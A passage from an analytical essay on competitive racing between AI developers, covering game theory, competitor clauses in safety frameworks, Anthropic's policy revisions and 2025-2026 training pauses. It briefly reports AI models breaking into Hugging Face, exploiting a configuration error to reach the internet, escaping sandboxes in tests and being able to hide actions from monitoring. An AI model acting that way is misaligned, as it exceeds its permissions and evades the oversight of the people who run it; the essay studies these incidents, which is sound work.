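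Reducing hostility would not help here, because the members are not hostile to one another. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the members share what they know, hold a vote, or each demand a more favourable estimate before acting alone. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers together. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the work.

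But a vote among AI developers would be biased, because people who judged the technology too dangerous to build are less likely to run a company that builds it. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this general problem and discuss including people in the vote who could not take the action themselves.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the original paper on the curse, emphasizes that paper's admission that people who defied the consensus have often done good. One example in the original paper is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. The original paper answers that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have made a little extra defiance useful in the past. The reply is more persuasive for products that a company can withdraw than for published weights. The calculation behind the curse also assumes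 that developers err independently. If they all rely on the same tests, the curse is weaker, but a vote is also less likely to correct the mistake.

### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, argued that a race to cut safety is avoidable. They identified five conditions that favour cooperation, four of which correspond to boxes in the payoff tables. Developers have more reason to take care if they all gain a lot when everyone takes care, if each loses little by taking care alone, if each gains little by rushing alone, and if they all do badly when everyone rushes. The fifth condition is trust, which the assurance game represents as the probability p.

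Outsiders can change several of these factors at once. Fines and liability make rushing less profitable, and customers who pay more for safe products reward care even when other companies rush. Askell and colleagues think these incentives are the most plausible reason why drug companies, which also gain from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Established industries bear more of the cost of their failures than AI companies do. Askell and colleagues thought AI companies therefore had weaker incentives to be safe, and that close competition among the leading ones would make cooperation harder.

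Fear of a shared disaster does not reliably stop developers from cutting safety. Suppose we changed the prisoner's dilemma so that both developers got −5 if both rushed. A would then take care if it expected B to rush, since 0 is better than −5. But it would still rush if it expected B to take care, since 4 is better than 3. This is the game of chicken. Askell and colleagues note that in such games, more trust that the other player will cooperate makes cooperating less attractive.

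### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes one company can improve the others' behaviour by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls this a "Race to the Top" and illustrates it with hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

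In the payoff tables, competition for scarce engineers raises the payoff to a company that takes care when others don't. This could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, or even make care the best choice whatever the others do. It should be effective at spreading practices that candidates can see and competitors can easily copy, such as publishing a safety method. It is less likely to persuade a competitor to give up months of its lead. The evidence is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, which he has an interest in believing.

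Amodei, the main advocate of the race to the top, concedes that the race to the bottom is real and that his strategy contains a tension. A leading company has more influence over the others, but it speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. He now also wants legislation with speed limits, so he does not expect the race to the top to be enough.

### Which harms do buyers punish?

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has more confidence in the market. In September 2026 he argued against an industry-wide slowdown, saying that people will not want AI agents that fail to do what they ask. He added that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to do the same (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He also counts on legal liability (Kitson, 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown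 calls*). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, likewise called the choice between speed and safe products a false one.

This argument is strong for some harms. If an agent deletes a customer's files or makes purchases nobody asked for, the customer notices, knows which product to blame and can switch to another. Companies would work on such faults even without a law or an agreement. The Muse delay shows that a company will sometimes wait for safety reasons, but one case, described by the company itself, is weak evidence of what it would do if a competitor were about to overtake it.

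The argument is weaker when the buyer is not the victim. A fraudster wants an agent that does exactly what he asks, and the people he cheats have no say in which model he uses. Zuckerberg's standard, that an agent should be aligned with its user, can make this problem worse. The argument is also weaker for harms spread thinly over everyone, such as declining trust in what people read online. Askell and colleagues doubt that a court could hold any one company responsible for such harms.

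Buyers also need to know how safe a product is. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor way for customers to judge safety if one failure could be catastrophic. A model can also do damage before anyone has bought it, as an OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face during a test.

Liability covers some victims that market pressure does not, because people who never bought the product may be able to sue. But a company cannot pay more than it and its insurers have, so a disaster that does ten times that much damage costs it no more than one that just bankrupts it. The company therefore has too little financial reason to prevent the largest disasters, and competition gives it a reason to risk them.

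## What may a company do under its framework when a competitor is less careful?

Several developers' frameworks contain a competitor clause, a passage that lets the company relax its safeguards or plans because of what a competitor has done. The usual justification is that the danger already exists once the competitor's model is available, so another similar model adds little to it.

### Added risk depends on the baseline

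This justification relies on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, rather than absolute risk, the total. Comparing a model with a baseline is easier than estimating the total. A company can test whether novices do better at a laboratory task with its model than with a search engine, without knowing how many people would ever attempt an attack.

How much risk a new model appears to add depends on the baseline the company compares it with. Suppose that 5% of novices complete a dangerous task without AI, 8% with the models of 2023, 17% with the company's previous model, 20% with a competitor's current model and 21% with the new model. Against these four baselines, the new model adds 16, 13, 4 and 1 percentage points respectively. The first two baselines are fixed, but the last rises each time a competitor releases a more dangerous model, which makes the company's own contribution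 appear smaller.

Other industries also use marginal risk, but rarely in this way. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art, which keeps standards from falling. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has killed more people. The closest parallel they found is in biology. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add little risk, but those laboratories are under strict regulatory oversight.

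### What the clauses allow

Williams and colleagues found that six companies judge their models against competitors', either openly or by implication. Anthropic's policy, which has changed the most, is discussed later. The other five companies' 2025 frameworks differ in the stage of the decision at which they make the comparison.

| Company | What the company compares | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
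| OpenAI (April 2025) | Whether another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires, under several conditions |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Whether similar models that are publicly available have weaker security | Google DeepMind may adjust its recommended security level |
| Meta (February 2025) | Whether the harm would occur without this particular Meta model | If it would, the model does not reach the "critical" threshold |
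| Microsoft (February 2025) | What the model adds to available tools, including models whose weights anyone can download | The answer helps decide whether the model has reached a capability level |
| Amazon (February 2025) | What the model adds to public research and existing tools, such as internet search | The answer helps decide whether the model has reached a threshold |

OpenAI's version is still the latest found. Google DeepMind has probably issued another since September 2025, because its version from that month was the third of the four that Zhu counted. Google DeepMind had already softened its clause once. In February 2025 it wrote that whether it adopted the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In September it removed that line but kept the view that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry applies them.

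OpenAI sets the most conditions for relaxing its safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that another developer has a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. The requirement to remain more protective is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it only keeps a company above the least careful competitor with a comparably dangerous model. If several companies adopted the same rule, all of them could end up only slightly more protective than that competitor.

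Meta's threshold itself depends on what other companies' models can do. Read literally, a model reaches it only if an attack would be impossible without that model. If two companies used this test and each released a model that could guide an attacker through the same plot, neither model would reach the threshold, because the attacker could still use the other. Neither company would have relaxed a safeguard, so neither would have a decision to announce. It is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice, and Amazon's wording may not cover other companies' models at all.

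Courts have already faced the argument that a harm would have happened without the defendant. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every operator liable. An AI company that drops a safeguard because of a competitor could be in a weaker legal position than one that never had it, since having used the safeguard shows that the company foresaw the harm.

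### What a company would have to show

To justify relaxing its safeguards, a company has to establish that the competitor's model is dangerous enough, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that the relaxation would not add meaningfully to the total risk. According to Williams and colleagues, the frameworks do not explain how companies would establish any of this.

Companies struggle to judge how dangerous even their own models are. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a company may have little more than press releases, which may exaggerate, and test results that are not comparable with its own. A company that overestimates the danger of its own model takes extra care, but if it overestimates the danger of a competitor's model, it may relax its safeguards in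 response to a danger that does not exist. Companies can reduce this uncertainty by testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

A competitor's safeguards are even harder to assess. Companies keep some of them secret, and a user cannot tell from a model's answers everything its developer did before release. Two companies may also use different methods that work equally well. Companies do not seem to have rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to measure a competitor's reliably.

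Even with perfect information about the competitor, the total risk stays the same only under certain conditions. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three: attackers must know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely, because models have different strengths that an attacker can combine. An attacker may also use the best-known product, in which case weaker safeguards on that product matter even if a riskier model exists elsewhere.

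The argument is weakest for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice to one user in 100,000 without a certain safeguard, and to one in a million with it. A careless competitor without the safeguard has 10 million users and harms 100 of them. Its carelessness affects only its own customers. A larger company with the safeguard has 200 million users and harms 200. If the larger company drops the safeguard to match its competitor, it harms 2,000, and the total rises from 300 to 2,100. Williams and colleagues think structural risks might grow in the same way as companies deploy more risky models.

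The risks of models escaping human control also add up across developers, like the 1% risks in the earlier example. If several models escaped, they could make matters worse by interacting with one another.

Relaxing a safeguard is therefore easiest to defend when the safeguard protects something already freely available. The EU's code of practice leaves room for relaxation in roughly this case. The code separates security measures, which protect the model itself, from safety measures, which limit what the model does. As Williams and colleagues read the code, a company is apparently allowed to compare its model with open models when it assesses security risks. That makes sense, because a thief gains little by stealing weights if equally capable ones are free to download. It is less clear whether companies may make such comparisons for safety risks, and the AI Act does not settle the question.

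### How small relaxations add up

Even if companies' judgements were accurate, a single careless company could lead the others to lower their safeguards quickly, or standards could slip so gradually that nobody noticed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that companies' use of marginal risk could cause such "risk creep".

Suppose companies regard a 5% increase in total risk as too small to matter, and between them they make twenty relaxations that each raise the current risk by that much. Together, these multiply the original risk by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65. The increases also grow, because each is 5% of a larger total. The first adds 5% of the original risk and the twentieth adds about 12.6%, but companies would regard both as too small to matter.

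The rule permits this because each relaxation becomes part of the baseline for the next. If the companies measured every change against the original level and shared a limit of 5%, the second relaxation would take the total to 10.25% above that level and break the limit. OpenAI's promise not to increase overall risk "meaningfully" leaves open whether the company would count earlier relaxations, including other companies'. The difficulty with a fixed baseline is that someone would have to decide which company gets to use the allowance.

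The 5% figure is an assumption, and nobody can measure a change of that size in the risk of a catastrophe. This makes gradual erosion harder to detect, because a company could honestly believe that relaxing its framework had added no risk.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. This commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not put those measures in place in time. The framework made an exception for an "extreme emergency" in which AI would help with the defence, such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

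In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the emergency exception with a much broader one, which it kept in its May 2025 revision. The new exception no longer required the competitor to be a bad actor or Anthropic to consult a government first. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

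Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this exception was in a footnote, so all of the policy's commitments were already conditional in principle. Many readers still took the pledge to pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

### Version 3.0 separates plans from recommendations

Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, citing a collective action problem. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for.

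For each threshold, the new policy therefore has one column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests. For AI that greatly speeds up research, it thinks the whole industry should have security roughly good enough to stop the best-resourced states from stealing a model. In its own column, Anthropic promises ambitious research projects on security, detailed logs of its AI development and tests of its models' alignment.

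Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to start with a high level of future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did less. It now starts with a lower level and promises to raise it only if it has a clear lead or its competitors do more. The change did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

Anthropic added disclosure requirements, including a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its public models and some internal ones and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it considers the industry's absolute risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how this affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that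 helps choose the board, must approve the report. These requirements don't prevent a release, but they make it harder for the company to use a competitor as an excuse without disclosing that it did.

### What Anthropic promises with and without a lead

The promises about competitors are in Appendix A. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

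The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed to get it. The promise lasts only while the company believes it has a significant lead. This matches the racing model, where a leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger.

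When Anthropic has no lead, its only promise to delay applies if it has strong evidence that all competitors that have highly capable models, or soon will, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until, as far as it can judge, its overall reduction of risk matches or exceeds theirs.

Anthropic also promises, more generally, to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost. It will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

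Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all about to have highly capable models, and one competitor has contained the risk while the other has not. Anthropic has no lead, and not all of its competitors are careful, so neither promise to delay applies. It only has to try to copy the careful competitor's better safeguards where that is practical. The promise to delay when all competitors are careful would help in an assurance game, but it no longer applies if even one developer is careless.

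A company may also go ahead because it knows too little about its competitors. Anthropic's promise to hold back applies only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead or strong evidence that everyone else is safe. It admits that it will often not know enough to tell whether either condition is met, and will then have to use its best judgement. Two careful companies with identical promises could each go ahead because neither had seen enough of the other's work.

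These promises are the same in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and is the newest version found. Anthropic has added that Appendix A does not prevent it from taking precautions in other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where the appendix does not require a pause. It added the point about pausing in April to make clearer that it had always been free to pause, as its policy page explains (Anthropic, 2026). In November, it used that freedom to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

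### Does Appendix A now apply?

Anthropic has changed its definition of a highly capable model more than it has changed its promises. In version 3.0, it was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. In version 3.4, it is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

They also meet it if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities advancing twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling the pace means two years' progress in one, so if better algorithms and more computing would normally make AI training nine times as effective in a year, they would have to make it 81 times as effective. The acceleration must also look likely to continue. A steady or slowing pace does not count, even if progress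 would have been much slower without AI.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company had told investors in an amended prospectus that it might meet the threshold imminently. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it filed another amendment in which it determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

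METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier pace, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra took this as a sign that the company had already crossed the threshold, in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The range was so wide that even reviewers with access to internal data could not be sure whether the models had crossed it.

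The announcement probably satisfies the first half of the condition for a delay, because Appendix A covers models that Anthropic will develop imminently as well as those it already has. But a delay is required only if Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that its competitors have all contained the risk.

### Karnofsky's defence and the critics

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, expected it to upset some people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post giving his own views, he says the old policy left an impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". He adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

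According to Williams and Freund, he also argues, more practically, that some of the highest security standards are not currently possible and that sufficient regulation looks unlikely. Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. The November announcement gives this argument some support. Anthropic declared a threshold met before it thought any released model had reached it, and it would have had much more to lose by doing so if the declaration required a pause.

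Critics can also point to the timing of the rewrite. The old policy required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only the higher one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but the policy no longer required it to make the detailed case at the lower threshold.

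Williams and Freund think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown the public and governments that the company considered the danger serious. A report that admits high risk while justifying a release is unlikely to have the same effect. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding the new disclosures. They would have liked more unconditional promises, such as minimum spending on the safety goals or board approval before the release of especially capable models.

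They still came to view the change more favourably than they had at first. They argue that if Anthropic had kept the pledge, it would have had to either pause and fall behind or use the pledge's exception, and that using the exception would have tempted it to claim that its extra risk was small. Dropping the pledge openly seemed better to them than keeping it without following it. This is a persuasive argument against a promise the company did not expect to keep, but it does not explain why Anthropic made so few smaller promises that it could have kept whatever its competitors did.

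The policy advocate Nathan Calvin thinks the change conflicts with Anthropic's stated concern for safety, as do its deals for computing power and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei answered by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including strict filters on biology and a delay to the Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that these were sacrifices, but suspects that in several cases the company had little choice.

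Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree more deeply about whether Anthropic needs to stay in front. Amodei rejects a pause in AI development because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He concedes that a company that is not the leader can still improve others' behaviour, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues from this concession that if Anthropic could set an example from second place, it has less reason to speed up the race in order to lead it, especially if its safety standards are as inadequate as Mowshowitz believes.

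Williams and Freund also argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone. When they wrote this in early 2026, they thought Anthropic was doing less than its own reasoning implied it should. Amodei has since proposed legislation with speed limits, but Calvin objects that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system.

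## Has competition weakened safety practice so far?

Anthropic loosened its promises because it expected the least careful developers to set the pace if careful ones paused. In 2025 several companies rushed their testing or published their safety reports late. In 2026, however, two of the leaders held back their own work even though this put them at some disadvantage. Deciding whether competition caused a lapse, or whether a company resisted it, requires estimating what the company would have done without rivals. Nobody can observe that, so the evidence is indirect, such as the reasons a company gives or how it behaved when it had a longer lead.

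### Short tests and late reports in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, down from months. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI hoped to release as early as the following week. One GPT-4 tester said that testers discovered some of the model's dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. METR, which evaluated o3 before its release, also said it had done so in a relatively short time.

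The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Both explanations may be right. The change fits the racing model, since OpenAI had a much longer lead when it tested GPT-4 than when it tested o3. But by 2025 OpenAI was releasing models more often, and a company without rivals might well spend less time on its tenth model than on its first. Such a company would have much less reason, though, to choose a release date that left some testers only a few days. If a dangerous ability takes two months of human work to find, a faster automated test may miss it.

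Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card, a document describing a model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. The company called the release experimental. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. It published one in August, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission.

Competition explains these late reports less well than it explains short tests. Writing up finished tests should not delay a launch by much. A company that has not finished its tests has released a model before knowing how dangerous it is, which is much worse, but outsiders cannot tell which happened until the report appears. A company without rivals might also publish late or not at all, because a safety report invites criticism and brings in little money. Competition probably mattered more to Google's decision to release an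 experimental model to the public. In xAI's case, some of the pressure to publish came from people who worked for its competitors.

### Did safety ratings fall?

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives a rough measure of change over time. For each edition, outside experts grade companies in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The institute then averages the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2.

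Most overall scores rose between July and December 2025, despite intense competition throughout those months. Anthropic's rose slightly, from 2.64 to 2.67 (a C+), OpenAI's from 2.10 to 2.31, and Google DeepMind's from 1.76 to 2.08. The score for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, rose from 0.37 to 1.02, while xAI's fell from 1.23 to 1.17.

This is weak evidence that competition did no harm. The institute changed some of its indicators between the two editions, and the experts could grade only what they could see. A company would lose no points for secretly halving its testing time and might gain some for publishing a fuller policy. The range of scores is more informative. Anthropic scored more than twice as high as xAI even though they compete in much the same market, so companies under competition still have considerable room to choose their safety practices.

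No company got better than a D in either edition for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI far more capable than today's. Such plans have little commercial value, so a company under competitive pressure would probably neglect them. But they are also very hard to write, because nobody yet knows how to control such systems, so a company with no rivals might not have scored much better.

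### OpenAI's pauses

In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because of what the model might be able to do in a cyberattack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing a model for this reason. Later that month, OpenAI announced a broader pause, prompted partly by the break-in at Hugging Face. It had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

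OpenAI had little reason to expect its closest rival to do the same. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier would have kept going. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Its models had just attacked another company, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A second attack could have driven away customers and investors, whatever its rivals were doing.

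In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and mistakes, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. During the pause, it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

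Withholding a finished model probably costs a company more than briefly pausing training, because it has already paid to build the model and competitors can sell their own in the meantime. OpenAI's decision to withhold its model is therefore the clearest case of the company choosing caution over immediate commercial gain. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so a company without rivals might have withheld it too.

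On 30 November OpenAI said that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". It also said that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and argued for shared standards on that basis. In the assurance game, OpenAI would be a player who cannot tell how likely the other is to take care. The company did not quantify the competitive harm, and it benefits from appearing to have made a sacrifice. Still, the statement is direct evidence that OpenAI considers its rivals when deciding how careful to be.

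Competition did not prevent the pauses, but it may have shortened them. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards in use. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company without rivals would have had much less to lose by waiting for that check.

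### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as damage control. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that the company postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei says no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay. The National reported that he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

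Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees to safety work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that the company suspended general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

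Anthropic could afford the delay. It had gone public on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading in a newly listed company is a poor measure of what a delay costs, especially as the essay also covered legislation and export controls, but there was no sign that investors punished the company for slowing down. A delay to pretraining also need not stop work on models that have already been pretrained.

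Competition may even have encouraged the delay. Anthropic sells itself partly on safety, and by November its main rival, OpenAI, had paused training twice. This would be Amodei's race to the top, with OpenAI setting the example. Other explanations fit the sequence equally well, including that Anthropic became more worried as its own models improved.

### Did restraint slow the field?

Anthropic kept training models while OpenAI paused. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how fast a leading developer is moving. Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal test scores, computing and staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR learned of three unreleased models that had finished training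 in July, in August–September and in September–October. The last two periods overlap with OpenAI's pauses.

METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace applies to well-specified tasks and compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including unreleased models made a large difference. Mowshowitz notes that with only the public models, one could still argue that there had been a single jump and otherwise no change of pace.

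*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The drop to 1.4 may mean that the field as a whole sped up less than Anthropic did. Employees who used the best internal model judged themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A gain that large did not show up in the finished models, so they were probably overestimating it or spending much of it on less important work.

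Faster development alone is not evidence that competition has weakened safety. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without that help. A company with no rivals would also have these tools and want to use them. Competition affects how a company uses the time it gains, because a developer with a secure lead could spend more of it on testing.

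The study also cannot show whether Anthropic's delay worked, because METR's data end in October and the delay began in November. Even a complete stop would have had a limited effect on the year's progress. A company working at twice the old pace makes two years' worth of progress in 52 weeks, and still makes about 1.8 years' worth if it does nothing for six of them. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year, and neither stopped all of the company's work.

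Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google claimed the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. The count comes from a reposted news article, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, customers who wanted a new model had an alternative while OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But Google was not knowingly exploiting Anthropic's delay, because Amodei announced it on 30 November, after all four releases. The models must also have been in development for some time before that. A delay to pretraining affects what a company can release months later, so any effect on the race would not yet have been visible.

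### Rivalry and secrecy

METR's study provides a better-documented example of harm from competition, because Anthropic itself gave rivalry as a reason for the redactions. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could also show others how to go faster, which would increase the risk. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

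Without rivals, both of these reasons would largely disappear. The safety argument for secrecy is good, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research would probably intensify the race. But secrecy leaves the public relying on METR's judgement, an arrangement METR itself considers less than ideal. The missing evidence also matters because the company's own account was too reassuring. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration overall.

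Anthropic invited the study and gave METR access that METR called unprecedented, so competition did not stop the company from opening its records to an outsider. It did limit what METR could pass on, including to other developers who might have slowed down if they could have seen how careful Anthropic was being.

### Races in simulation

Researchers can watch a simulated AI race from beginning to end, which nobody can do with the real one. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions, held over four years, of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players act as leading AI companies and governments. The players decide what to research and which policies to adopt as AI becomes more powerful, and facilitators work out the consequences.

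Races often destabilised the game, and good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong incentives to compete. Players made international agreements but found them difficult to keep. Weak cybersecurity also mattered, because a player could quickly erase a rival's lead by stealing its work.

The game shows how people may reason when they know they are in a race. It is much weaker evidence of how often real companies cut safety. The findings come from the facilitators' experience of running the sessions, and no comparison group played without rivals. The designers also decided how dangerous AI would be and how much a lead would be worth, so they built in some of the conditions that make racing attractive. Players risk nothing outside the room, and they know the session will end.

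The experiment described earlier comes closer to isolating a cause because it relates each choice to the player's position in the race, and players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. But its players only chose between a safe and an unsafe option, while an executive has to decide whether to test for a ninth day after finding nothing in the first eight.

### How to tell competition from other causes

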